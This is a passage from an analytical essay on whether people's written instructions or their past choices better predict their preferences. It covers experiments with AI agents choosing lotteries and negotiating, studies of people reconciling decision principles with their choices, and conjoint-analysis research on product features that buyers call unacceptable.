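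The experiment gave each person four opportunities to show this effect or a closely related one, and 75% of participants did so at least once. For people who never did, the two agents were almost equal, at 78% with the past choices and 77% with the instructions. For people who did so all four times, the estimates were 67% and 61%. The evidence that the gap widens was only marginal with Claude. It was much clearer when the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, where the gap went from about two points in favour of the instructions to about ten in favour of the choices.

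Claude's instructions may have been better for reasons other than people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. Claude wrote 1,546 characters on average, compared with 239 for participants. Participants may have been able to describe their preferences quite well but seen no point in typing for ten minutes when most of the prizes were a few dollars. A fairer test would limit Claude to 239 characters or pay people to write more. Claude also used "expected" and "value" more often, while participants more often used "highest" and "chance". Some participants may have known what they wanted and lacked only the statistical vocabulary.

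The researchers also used software to score how similar the two sets of instructions were in meaning. The closer a person's text was to Claude's, the smaller the difference between the two agents' match rates. This fits their explanation, but similarity accounted for only about 2% of the variation in that difference. The scores also don't show whether a person's text resembled Claude's because of clear thinking or because of its length or vocabulary.

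Another possibility is that Claude writes in a way that suits Claude as a reader. The analysis with GPT-5.4 counts against this, since GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it read Claude's texts, compared with 72% when it read people's own instructions. But it reached only 71% with texts that GPT-5.4 had written, so having an AI write the instructions does not guarantee an improvement.

Some of the disagreement between instructions and old choices may also be deliberate revision, with people writing exactly what they meant. A participant who disliked some of her old choices may have written instructions for how she would rather have chosen. If so, she should have followed her new rule in the next 13 questions, which should have helped the agent that read it. The old choices predicted better, so revision probably wasn't the main reason for the gap. It may still have happened in some cases, because people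 can adopt a rule and then fall back into old habits a few minutes later.

### Which people should hand over what

For some participants, the instructions gave better predictions than the past choices did. But one question out of 13 moves a match rate by nearly eight points, so one lucky guess could decide which method did better for a given person. The results therefore don't show who should write instructions and who should supply examples. Testing whether some people are reliably better at writing instructions would require many more questions per person.

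Overall, 36% of participants picked the agent that served them worse. Most participants (61%) picked the agent with their past choices, and 29% of this group would have done better with the other agent. Among those who picked the agent with their written instructions, 47% would have done better with the other one.

Their picks did make sense given what they believed. Ellis and Huang paid them 25 cents for each agent whose score they guessed correctly, and 82% had picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But people who relied on their instructions thought, on average, that the instructions would predict better than their past choices, when in fact the choices predicted better. They had also written worse instructions than the people who handed over their choices. Those who handed over their choices were right about which agent was better on average, but greatly overestimated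 its lead.

When participants explained their decision, 76% mentioned what the AI could do and only 49% mentioned how well they could communicate. Another language model sorted these explanations, so the percentages are approximate. This focus on the AI's abilities may be part of the problem, since the agents differed only in what people had given them.

### When instructions and past choices disagree

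In practice, an assistant will often have both an instruction from its user and a history of the user's choices. Ellis and Huang tested this case by giving a third agent both. With Claude, this agent matched 72% of choices, fewer than the agent that had only the history.

The loss came from the about 26% of cases in which the two single-source agents made different predictions. In these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 66% of the time and GPT-5.4 40% of the time.

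When the two agents disagree on a question with two options, exactly one must be right. The overall gap of 3.3 points implies that the agent given past choices was right in about 56% of conflicts and the agent given instructions in about 44%. An agent that always sided with the past choices would therefore get about 56% of the disputed questions right. The combined agent got 52% right with Claude and 59% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have had some ability to recognise when the instructions were the better guide, but its three-point margin over 56% is too small to be confident of that.

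Ellis and Huang suggest that the models differ because of how their developers trained them. Anthropic trains Claude partly on written principles, a method called constitutional AI. The researchers say this method gives priority to a user's stated goals, while the RLHF that OpenAI uses does not. This is conjecture, because the experiment didn't vary the training and the two models differ in many other ways. Also, as Hadfield and Koh explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the developer supplies the principles in constitutional AI. Those principles may include respecting what users ask for, but training on them doesn't in itself teach a model to give more weight to a user's written instructions than to her past choices.

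The word "instructions" might be a simpler explanation. The prompt for the agent that saw only the participant's text used that word for it, and a model may treat an instruction as something to obey. If the combined agent's prompt also used the word, the researchers could relabel the text as "notes about my preferences" and see whether Claude still sided with it two times in three.

It is also debatable whether Claude was wrong to follow the written instructions. Ellis and Huang judge the agents by how well they predict, and by that standard it was wrong. But a participant might look at her 13 choices, regret the gambles and write "no more long shots". An agent that kept taking long shots because she used to take them would be ignoring her revision. The experiment had no reconciliation stage, so nobody asked participants which of their disputed instructions were changes of mind and which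 were poor descriptions of their earlier choices. An agent could ask, at least when the stakes justify the interruption.

### Later choices as the standard

All the match rates are calculated as if the 13 new choices correctly showed what a person wants. This favours the agent with the past choices when a participant makes the same mistake in both sets of choices, such as misreading the statistics, because that agent can learn the mistake and score well by repeating it.

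Ellis and Huang chose gambles for money partly to limit this problem. They point out that this setting leaves out some well-known reasons why people's words and actions diverge, such as temptation and the wish to look good. Where those reasons apply, a high match rate could be a bad sign. Someone whose order history is mostly crisps might tell a shopping agent to buy healthy food. An agent that copies her history would predict her next order better, but she might well prefer one that follows her instructions. The experiment can't show which agent would serve her better, because that depends on whether her choices or her instructions deserve more trust.

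The new questions also closely resembled the old ones. Two were old questions with every prize multiplied by ten, and most of the others had slightly altered prizes or probabilities. Examples are most useful when new cases resemble old ones, whereas people often write rules for cases they haven't met. A good follow-up would ask about insurance or a job offer with an uncertain bonus, where a participant's instructions might do better compared with her past choices.

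The match rate also counts every error equally. In one hard question, both lotteries paid the same on average, so the wrong answer did not reduce the participant's expected earnings. A measure like Wilde's regret, which weighs each error by how much the person loses, could show a smaller or larger difference between instructions and choices than three points.

### Different instructions for the same goal

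In the lottery experiment, one person's instructions may work worse than another's because she wrote them badly or because her preferences are harder to describe. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) removed the difference in preferences by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller's agent could fall back on a trade-in value of $18,000 and the buyer's on a dealer price of $22,000, so the two sides had $4,000 to divide if they made a deal and got nothing if they didn't.

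Each participant wrote instructions for both roles, and her bonus was the average gain of her two agents divided by 1,000. If one agent sold the car for $20,500 and the other bought one for $19,000, their gains were $2,500 and $3,000, and she earned $2.75. She could simulate negotiations as often as she liked before submitting her instructions.

Although everyone wanted the same thing, the results were at least as spread out as when people negotiated with each other directly. Some of this spread could be chance, since the same instructions can lead a language model to different deals. But measured characteristics of the writers, such as personality and gender, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no access to them. Numerical encodings of the instructions explained 63%, but this figure may be too high, because such encodings contain many numbers and can fit part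 of any set of results by chance unless researchers test them on new negotiations.

*Agentic Interactions* introduces the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's goal. The negotiation probably also measures bargaining skill, since a person who doesn't know how to haggle will give the agent a poor strategy, however clearly she writes. Style matters too, as a large competition between negotiating agents showed in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Warmer agents reached deals more often, while long conversations, which were typical of dominant agents, tended to end without a deal.

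Participants also saw examples of good and bad instructions. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk Imas gave about the study, the bad examples set strict limits, such as a minimum price, while the good ones described a strategy and the overall goal. This hints that strict limits make poor instructions for haggling, though the notes don't give results for each kind.

Wilde and colleagues suspected that people write poor rules because they don't see the rules' drawbacks. Here, people could watch their instructions at work in simulations and rewrite them, yet large differences remained. Some participants may have run few simulations, and others may have seen a bad deal without knowing which sentence had caused it.

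No independent team appears to have repeated the lottery experiment. The analysis with GPT-5.4 used the same participants' words and choices, so it tests whether the result holds with another model, but not with other people. A related experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, used interviews instead to put people's wishes into words. AI agents bought and sold goods for 69 Anthropic employees, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell, what they would pay and how their agent should behave, and Anthropic turned the answers into the agent's instructions.

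Interviews might close some of the gap that Ellis and Huang found, because an interviewer can ask about cases that people forget when they write instructions. *Project Deal* didn't compare its interviews with past choices, and asking participants whether they were satisfied would be a poor substitute. In part of the experiment, a weaker model represented some of the employees, who got worse deals without noticing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. A proper test would interview people about the same lotteries and check the resulting instructions against their next 13 choices.

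## Choosing principles, then breaking them

Unlike Ellis and Huang, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people whether they stood by their rules or their choices when the two disagreed. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first decided which general principles they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. They then made 33 sets of choices. In a final reconciliation stage, they saw each case where they had broken a principle they had adopted, and could change the principle, the choices, both or neither.

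The researchers wrote the principles, and people only endorsed them. This avoids the problem of badly written instructions, because everyone considered the same precise statements.

### Handing a choice over to a principle

The experiment used six principles that economists have long treated as requirements of rational choice. One is transitivity, which requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to also choose A over C. For example, a participant who takes $10 for certain over a coin toss for $22, and the coin toss over a 10% chance of $30, should also take the certain $10 over the 10% chance of $30.

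Independence requires that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after the experimenter mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Suppose she takes the certain $3 over the 80% chance of $4 from the last section. The experimenter now tosses two coins and lets her play the lottery she picks if both land heads, but gives her nothing otherwise. The coins affect both options equally, so she should still choose the $3. People who show the common ratio effect break independence, because they switch to the $4 when they see the same options as a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4.

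Participants saw each principle as a diagram with coloured circles for the lotteries and a written description underneath. They knew only that the lotteries could pay between $0 and $30. To give them a reason to answer honestly, the researchers made payment depend on whether they adopted each principle. If the final draw picked transitivity, for example, a participant would choose between lotteries A and B and then between B and C. Suppose she chose A and then B. The researchers then played out A for her if she had adopted transitivity, and otherwise let her choose between A and C. Adopting a principle therefore meant giving up a choice, which people generally dislike.

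Some people might still adopt any rule an experimenter offers them. To detect this, Nielsen and Rehbeck added a deliberately bad "opposite" of each principle, with the same format and payment. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C gets C rather than A. A participant who was merely complying, or who wanted to avoid a decision, would adopt the opposites as readily as the principles.

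About 85% of participants adopted each principle and about 10% adopted its opposite, so mere compliance can't explain much of the support. But adopters broke principles 30% of the time, not significantly different from the 24% among non-adopters. The 24% is imprecise because so few people declined a principle, but Nielsen and Rehbeck found similar rates for the two groups (42% for adopters and 39% for non-adopters) in an online experiment with 500 people that tested only independence. We can't infer much about everyday choices from any of these rates, because the researchers deliberately picked lotteries that had led people to break the principles in earlier studies.

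### How people settled the conflicts

The reconciliation screen showed the principle next to the choices that broke it, along with what the principle would have required. Its wording was neutral, and it didn't mark any answer as right. Participants dealt with one conflict at a time and had six on average.

Many of the conflicts involved a third principle, dominance. Under this principle, people should choose one lottery over another if it gives them at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money and a better chance of reaching at least one amount.

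| Principle | Conflicts | Choices changed to fit | Principle dropped | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six principles | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the cases missing from each row, people changed both the principle and the choices, or changed their choices and still broke the principle.

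People who settled a conflict were more than three times as likely to change their choices as to drop the principle, whereas the warehouse users favored their choices over their rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck read the changed choices (47%) as mistakes in choosing and the dropped principles (13%) as principles adopted by mistake.

The 47% figure averages very different results. People changed their choices in about three quarters of conflicts involving transitivity and two other fairly simple principles, but in about a third of those involving dominance, independence and a principle related to independence, which all involve mixing lotteries. Dominance accounted for 41% of the conflicts, so a different set of lottery questions would have produced a different average.

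Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether people cared less about the principles that involve mixing or had trouble seeing how they had broken them. The second explanation seems likely for dominance, because more people adopted it than any other principle (90%), yet they left about half of their conflicts with it unresolved.

The opposites also show how often people will change a choice to fit a bad rule, which they did in 20% of conflicts. People who adopt bad rules may be unusual, but Nielsen and Rehbeck found a similar rate among participants who had adopted both a principle and its opposite. These participants changed their choices to fit the opposite in 19% of conflicts and to fit the principle in 40%. A habit of obeying whatever rule one has adopted could therefore explain a fair share of the revisions in the laboratory, but not why people revised more often to fit good rules than bad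 ones.

### Whether the second answer deserves more weight

Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that people's answers in the reconciliation stage are a better guide to what they want than their earlier ones. A participant saw coloured circles rather than actual lotteries when she adopted independence, and prizes and chances but no principle when she chose between lotteries. In the reconciliation stage she sees all of this together, with an explanation of how her choices conflict with the principle, so she has more information than she had at either earlier point. She also adopted the principle before anyone pointed out a conflict, so they say she is in effect taking her own advice.

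If she drops independence after seeing what it requires, that decision is as well informed as a decision to change her lottery choices, so the argument gives no reason to favour principles over choices.

More information helps only if people use it, and in 37% of conflicts they changed nothing. Some of them were probably tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise a principle and 40% the last time, though that rise could be chance. In another version of the experiment, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they adopted more principles, faced more conflicts, and left 33% unresolved at first and 65% at the end. But tiredness is a poor explanation for the third of conflicts that people left unresolved at the first opportunity.

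Some participants may have wanted to keep the principle in general but make an exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite earlier work by economists who consider this natural. This explanation fits badly with the instructions, though, which told participants not to adopt a principle if they could think of situations where it "would not give you your favorite option". Participants may also have been indifferent, since someone who likes both lotteries equally has no reason to change her choice.

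People who did settle their conflicts may have done so because they wanted to look consistent. The opposites catch participants who agree with everything, but not those who can tell which principles an economist would consider sensible and revise their choices to match. Placing each sensible principle among absurd ones may even have made the sensible ones easier to spot.

The online experiment gives more reason for doubt. On its reconciliation screen, people chose whether to keep the principle, and whether to keep their own lottery choices or switch to the ones it required. When the principle was independence, they changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, dropped it in 24% and left 40% unresolved. When it was the opposite of independence, the figures were 31%, 22% and 41%. In this sample, a changed choice was not evidence that people found independence compelling, because they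 changed their choices just as often to fit a bad rule. The researchers attribute this to noisier answers online. Independence is also the hardest of the six principles to grasp, which is why they chose it as a stress test.

The 500 people also answered ten questions from tests of cognitive reflection, which use puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped independence in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% of conflicts and dropped independence in 30%.

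This is a problem for the argument from better information. If understanding the conflict leads people to side with independence, the more reflective participants should have sided with it more often. Another possible explanation is that people who doubt their own reasoning deferred to a rule that looked official. But the researchers found no such link with reflection scores for the opposite of independence, and deference should have produced one there too.

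Response times don't establish why people changed their choices to fit a principle. Those who changed their choices to fit independence made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for those who dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that a quick answer may reveal a strong preference, or that people rely on a principle when a choice is hard. One participant, who switched every lottery choice that conflicted with the principle, wrote that those choices "were the ones that troubled me most to choose". But someone who simply wanted to defer would also have been quick.

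### Arguing with people about their choices

Economists and psychologists had been showing people that their choices broke principles for decades before this. Nielsen and Rehbeck describe work published in 1968 in which Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to make them break such principles, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Discussing their errors with an expert put fairly strong pressure on them to change.

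In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky instead gave people written arguments for and against their earlier choices. Few changed their minds. The experiment had only 29 participants and used no real money, but it was fairer in that people could read a case for breaking the principle.

In the example with the two coins, a defender of independence will say that the coins affect both options equally, so they can't be a reason to switch. A critic will reply that without the coins the $3 is certain, and that giving up a certain gain and ending up with nothing hurts in a way that losing a long shot does not. A participant who hears only the defender may conclude that her switch was a mistake, while one who also hears the critic may decide that she had a good reason for it.

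More recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse support Slovic and Tversky. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, these experiments met modern standards and presented participants with statements that challenged their choices in a particular situation. Participants often stood by choices that broke the principle and considered them reasonable.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had first approved the principle in the abstract and never read a case against it. Those who disliked it from the start had no conflict between it and their choices to review. All of these differences would tend to make violations look more like mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck find Slovic and Tversky's result somewhat reassuring, because people who resist an experimenter's arguments are evidently not desperate to please. But people may find it harder to go back on a principle they have just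 adopted than to resist an experimenter's arguments.

### Pointing out the inconsistency and nothing else

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell University students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and posed the same choice in several ways. For instance, a prize might depend on two 50% chances in a row in one version and on a single 25% chance in another. If a student's answers differed, the screen showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently or whether the choices should be the same. She could then change either choice, swap both or leave them alone. The researchers did not argue with students or ask them to adopt anything.

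The main results come from 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. When their choices conflicted, they made them consistent in 46.0% of cases. As a check, the researchers also asked about pairs of choices that already agreed, and students changed only 1.9% of those. Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies that students committed fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Intransitive choices fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. The exception was the principle that, roughly, an option a person has already passed up should not affect what she chooses next. Students broke it about as often at the end as at the start.

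Benjamin and colleagues conclude that most of the violations were mistakes. The low rate of 1.9% shows that people don't change their answers just because someone asks about them. But it doesn't rule out that students wanted to look consistent, since students who wanted that would also leave a consistent pair alone.

The second session provides a better test. Students who only wanted to remove contradictions could settle on the safer investment in one session and the riskier one in the next. If they were discovering what they wanted, their final answers in the two sessions should agree more than their first answers did. Agreement was 68.1% for first answers and 72.2% for final answers, or 72.5% and 77.7% among students who faced the same amounts of money both times. Students' preferences therefore became only slightly more stable across sessions, whereas their inconsistencies within a session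 fell by nearly two thirds.

When students left an inconsistency alone, they said 57% of the time that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices, and 25% of the time that some of the options were equally good. The second answer suggests that many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's unresolved conflicts may have come from indifference. Students who did revise said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the principle, arguing that the questions had helped students understand their preferences. But a student whose wants changed may have constructed her preference while answering, in which case her first choice was not a mistake when she made it.

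### What the figure of 70% counts

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* reports that roughly 70% of violations were intentional, nearly the opposite of Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion. The experiment took place at the University of Bonn in 2022. The main results cover 237 people (coincidentally the same number as returned at Cornell) and four principles, including transitivity and dominance but not independence.

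The Bonn researchers thought the absurd opposites had made the sensible principles look better, so they left the opposites out. They also called each principle a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. In the last stage, every participant reviewed all their choices related to a principle together, whether or not they had adopted or broken it. On average, 61% adopted each principle, compared with 85% in Ohio, though support for dominance remained high at 83%.

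With 237 people and four principles, there were 948 cases to classify. In 59% of them, the person never broke the principle, before or after the review. The researchers set aside another 16% as ambiguous. That left 240 cases, about a quarter of the total. In 167 of these (70%), the person broke the principle both before and after the review and ended up not wanting it, which the researchers call an intentional violation. In the other 73, the person changed their choices to fit the principle and ended up wanting it, so the researchers call the original violation a mistake.

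Judging by the violation rates, people broke the principle in about 380 cases before the review. Fewer than half of these violations (44%) count as intentional; 19% count as mistakes and 37% as neither.

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. In the Bonn results, a person who declines transitivity, breaks it and changes nothing counts as an intentional violator. Nielsen and Rehbeck had no conflict between rules and choices to show such a person, and Humphrey and Kruse had criticised them for leaving these people out. The criticism is fair if the question is whether an economist may treat transitivity as a standard for everyone. But someone who never adopted transitivity has broken no rule of her own, so her choices don't help us decide whether rule-breaking choices are mistakes.

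The Bonn researchers repeated the analysis using only people who had adopted the principle at the start. Among the clear cases, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each principle, to 13% for dominance, between 43% and 45% for transitivity and a principle called consistency, and 62.5% for the principle related to independence. Mistakes therefore clearly outnumbered intentional violations only for dominance among people who broke a rule they had adopted.

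Even these results depend on how one interprets people who do nothing. If a participant has adopted a principle and leaves everything as it is, researchers in both experiments count her case as unclear. If she has declined the principle, the Bonn researchers count the same inaction as deliberate rejection. This may read too much into it because, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a principle and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let it choose for her. In about 90% of the Bonn cases, people never changed their decision about the principle. Among the cases counted as deliberate rejection, 71% involved people who had declined the principle from the start. In the other 29%, people changed their decision about it, so some clearly rejected a principle after seeing what it required of them.

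### A reason to break dominance

The Bonn researchers also wanted people to be able to see why they might break a principle. For example, participants chose between the two lotteries below. The computer drew a number from 1 to 100 to decide the column, and the percentages give each column's chance.

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

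Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. The first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first dominates. But if the number falls in the last column, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and knows that she would have won €30 with the other. She might take the second lottery to avoid this regret. Regret could also make her prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

When displays showed which prizes went together, 52% of participants broke dominance at least once. The researchers gave another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and overall chances, the format Nielsen and Rehbeck had used. None of them broke dominance. Nielsen and Rehbeck had seen many violations with that format because they had picked lotteries in which comparing the lists line by line is misleading.

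For each of the other three principles, between 71% and 87% of the clear violations still counted as intentional with the plain lists. The researchers conclude that the display doesn't affect whether people break principles intentionally or by mistake. This remains unknown for dominance, because there were no violations to classify with the plain lists.

This result complicates the idea that we should favor the better-informed answer. The table contains everything in the plain lists and also shows which prizes go together, so people who saw it were better informed in that sense, and they broke dominance far more often. Yet the lists make it much easier to see which lottery offers the better chances. Which display leads to the better choice depends on whether a person wants to take regret into account, and the principle as the researchers stated it covers only money.

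An experiment could test whether people broke dominance because of regret or because they misjudged the chances. The researchers would promise never to reveal which number the computer had drawn, so that someone who won nothing could not know what she had missed. If people then followed dominance even with the table in front of them, regret was probably why they had broken it before, and they may have wanted a version of the principle with an exception. If they still broke it, they had more likely misjudged the chances.

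### When to set a choice aside

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) question the word "mistake". They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but unlimited skill at working out the best option, would choose differently. Such a choice need not be a mistake, because a person who takes a mental shortcut to save effort may be acting sensibly, even if an hour with a calculator would have led her to choose another lottery. Some of the choices that people revised in Ohio may have been sensible shortcuts of this kind.

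They also argue that anyone who sets aside some of a person's choices as unreliable should worry more about discarding a good choice than about keeping a bad one. Another test may still identify the bad choice, while discarding a good one can mean overruling what the person really wanted. This is a reason to set a choice aside only when the person herself has revised it, not merely because it broke a principle she had adopted.

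In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim and colleagues also tested whether the common ratio effect comes from misunderstanding the lotteries. Their comprehension checks did not explain the effect, which suggests that people who switch from the $3 to the $4 usually know what they are choosing between. But the same checks missed a substantial share of the errors in similar tasks without risk, where there was an objectively best answer. A person can understand both lotteries and still fail to work out which one she prefers.

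## Product features that buyers call unacceptable

The principles in the Ohio and Bonn experiments came from economists, but shoppers also make up their own rules, such as "I would never buy a laptop with a three-hour battery". In the 1980s, market researchers were checking whether people kept to such rules. They asked buyers to name the product features they would reject under any circumstances, and then to judge products that had them. This is probably the oldest direct test of "never" rules.

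The rules come up in conjoint analysis, a method for working out how much a buyer values each feature of a product from her judgements of whole products. Green, Krieger and Wind (2001) describe a study of credit cards with 12 attributes, such as the annual price, each with two to six versions. These combine into 186,624 different cards, too many for anyone to judge, so researchers pick a small set (64 is enough here) in which the attributes vary independently. Respondents rate the cards, rank them or choose between them. Software then gives each feature a number, called its part-worth, so that adding up the numbers reproduces the respondents' judgements as closely as possible.

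If part-worths are added up, a good feature can always make up for a bad one, as in the warehouse software's cost formula. Shoppers don't always seem to choose this way. *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (Green and Srinivasan, 1990) cites research in which people first rejected every option with an unacceptable feature and then weighed up only the rest. Some commercial programs copied this order by asking each respondent which features were "totally unacceptable" and treating the answers as hard constraints. This also shortened the interview, which mattered because people who have to judge products on many attributes at once get overloaded and start taking shortcuts.

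### Whether "never" meant never

Green, Krieger and Bansal (1988), in *Completely Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, tested whether people who had called a product feature completely unacceptable stood by that answer when they judged full product descriptions that included it. Respondents often ignored their earlier answers. The wording of the instructions also affected the results.

Noreen Klein had found much the same in an earlier study. According to Green and Srinivasan, a significant fraction of the respondents in both studies treated an "unacceptable" feature as only very undesirable, so they could still accept a product that had it if the product was good enough in other ways. Green and Srinivasan don't say how large the fraction was, and if it was only a few per cent, respondents' mistakes could explain it.

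They also report two studies of real decisions that suggest the opposite. Srinivasan asked MBA students which job features they would find totally unacceptable, and several months later none of the 54 had taken a job with such a feature. In a study of coffee buyers, less than 1% of the coffee they bought came from brands they had called totally unacceptable.

I don't think either result shows that people obey their own rules when tempted. A student could break her rule only if she had an offer that violated it, and she may never have applied for such jobs. The sample is also small. If 5% of students broke their rules, a group of 54 would still contain no violations about 6% of the time. People also buy little of most coffee brands they dislike, whether or not they have ruled them out. It would be more useful to compare the ruled-out brands with brands that the same people rated as poor but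 acceptable.

Still, the wording of Srinivasan's question may explain part of the difference. He asked students whether they would reject any job with the feature, "no matter how attractive" the job was in every other respect. Someone who merely dislikes the feature may well realize from this wording that she would sometimes accept it. One commercial interview went further and followed every such answer by asking whether the respondent would never buy a product with that feature, even if it was the most attractive on everything else. Green and Srinivasan recommend such wording to researchers who want to take the answers literally. They add that respondents should see the full range of features before they rule any out, since a person can't say that nothing would make up for a short battery life until she knows what else is on offer.

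The stakes also differed, because the students and coffee drinkers faced the consequences of their decisions, while a respondent who accepts an unacceptable laptop in a questionnaire doesn't have to use it. Since the studies differ in both wording and stakes, we can't tell from them which matters more.

### When software deletes the product

Suppose a respondent calls a three-hour battery unacceptable, although she would accept one for $200 off the price. (The numbers are invented.) Two laptops cost the same. One has a four-hour battery and little memory, and the other has a three-hour battery and extra memory that is worth $250 to her. She would buy the second, which is worth $50 more to her. A program that removes every laptop with a three-hour battery will predict that she buys the first.

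Mehta, Moore and Pavia (1992), in *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, compared deletion with a milder treatment that replaced the hard constraint with a large penalty weight. They gave the unacceptable feature the low value it would have received if the respondent had not been asked to rule anything out and had instead rejected the feature in her comparisons. This predicted people's preferences better than deletion did. It did no better than a model that ignored the "unacceptable" answers, but it used about 30% fewer paired comparisons. The stated rules therefore saved respondents some time but gave the researchers little information that the comparisons would not have provided.

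In the two studies where people broke their rules, deleting products with an unacceptable feature did no such harm. Green and Srinivasan report that the software predicted people's first choices about equally well whether it ruled out the unacceptable feature or just gave it the lowest value. A product with a heavily penalised feature will rarely come first, so the two methods usually produce the same winner. They differ when the product is outstanding in other ways, which is when a buyer is most likely to make an exception.

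Deleting features also hides respondents' mistakes. Once the program has removed three-hour batteries from the interview, the respondent never sees a laptop that might change her mind, so her later choices can't contradict her rule. Sawtooth Software, which sells conjoint programs, warns its customers that respondents are "too willing" to discard features this way, and advises against asking which features are unacceptable at all. The company says researchers who do ask should ask about every attribute. Otherwise the attributes that people can veto may look more important than the rest.

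Still, choices are not a neutral standard for judging rules. When one researcher asked MBA students directly how important various features of a job were, they ranked salary sixth, while conjoint analysis put it first. Green and Srinivasan attribute this to bias in the direct answers, because salary is a sensitive subject, and they are probably right. But they also describe experiments in which the apparent importance of price rose by seven percentage points when researchers added two intermediate prices to the original three, keeping the highest and lowest the same. A penalty weight inferred from people's judgements can therefore depend partly on which options the researcher showed them.

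### Letting choices suggest the rule

Johnson and Orme (2007), in *A New Approach to Adaptive CBC*, reversed the order by starting with buyers' choices and asking about their rules afterward. (CBC stands for choice-based conjoint, the version of conjoint analysis in which people choose between products instead of rating them.) Their program records which products a buyer rejects, proposes a rule that would explain the rejections and asks her to confirm it. They tested it on laptops described by ten attributes.

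In such an interview, a buyer might first put together the laptop she would like, seeing what each feature adds to the price, and choose a four-hour battery. The program then generates 40 other laptops that each differ from hers in two to four features. It shows them five at a time, and she marks each one as a possibility or not. After three screens, she has seen three laptops with a three-hour battery and rejected them all. The program now asks whether a three-hour battery would be completely unacceptable. If she says yes, it leaves out the remaining laptops with that battery. It keeps them if she says no, perhaps because the three she rejected were also expensive.

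A buyer can only confirm rules that fit her choices so far, and only one per screen. Johnson and Orme added these limits because respondents in earlier interviews had been quick to call features unacceptable when they were probably just undesirable. In their experiment, confirmed rules removed an average of 8 of the 40 laptops. Each buyer then compared the laptops she had marked as possibilities in groups of three, choosing one from each group until only one was left.

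The program has to ask whether a feature is unacceptable because buyers often avoid features by coincidence. Suppose a buyer keeps about half the laptops, and there are 20 features she doesn't care about, each of which appears in four laptops. The chance that she turns down all four laptops with a given feature is about 1 in 16, so on average she will seem to avoid one or two of the 20 by chance. Johnson and Orme found a similar problem when they simulated a respondent that weighed features against each other and had no rules at all. They could explain all of its answers as if it had looked at only two of the 37 features.

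Asking buyers to confirm a rule has its own weakness. The program proposes the rule when all of a buyer's choices so far fit it, so someone with no firm view about batteries may say "yes" and form one on the spot. Every laptop she sees afterwards obeys the rule. The design therefore guarantees a low rate of rule-breaking choices, which can't count as evidence that the rule was right. Johnson and Orme could have tested it by including one excellent, cheap laptop with a three-hour battery near the end. It would also help to ask buyers for a reason, and Sawtooth Software's *Sections and Flow for Adaptive CBC Surveys* explains how researchers can add a question about why a feature is a "must-have". An answer such as "I work on trains" would also help them see when the rule might not apply.

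Johnson and Orme didn't treat confirmed rules as absolute either. Their statistical method pulls each person's part-worths towards the group average, so an unacceptable feature gets a strongly negative value that a laptop with good enough other features could still outweigh.

To test whether the new adaptive interview predicted choices better, the study compared 282 people who took it with 277 who answered 18 ordinary choice questions. Everyone had first made three choices, each among four laptops, and then chosen among the three winners. Both interviews predicted the first three choices about equally well (56% for the adaptive interview and 57% for the ordinary one). The adaptive interview predicted the fourth choice correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary one and 33% for guessing.

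The fourth choice is harder to predict. If someone always picks the same brand, all three laptops in the final will be that brand, so the prediction depends on what she cares about next. The adaptive interview collected more of this information, but it took 11.6 minutes instead of 5.4 and included the stage where people built their own laptop. When the researchers left out the data from one stage at a time, they found that the building stage contributed most. They never ran the interview without the confirmation questions, so it is unknown how much those added. In a second study, of recreational equipment, the advantage on the final choice shrank to 62% against 60%, which could be chance. Both researchers worked for Sawtooth Software, which sells such programs, though they reported the weaker result and acknowledged that they had no data on actual purchases.

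### Shopping instructions in an e-mail

In all these interviews, people choose their rules from a list. In *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules* (2011), Min Ding, John Hauser and colleagues instead asked participants to write an e-mail, in their own words, telling a friend how to choose a mobile phone for them. Participants could include absolute rules, trade-offs or both. They had a reason to take care because they might receive a phone picked according to their instructions.

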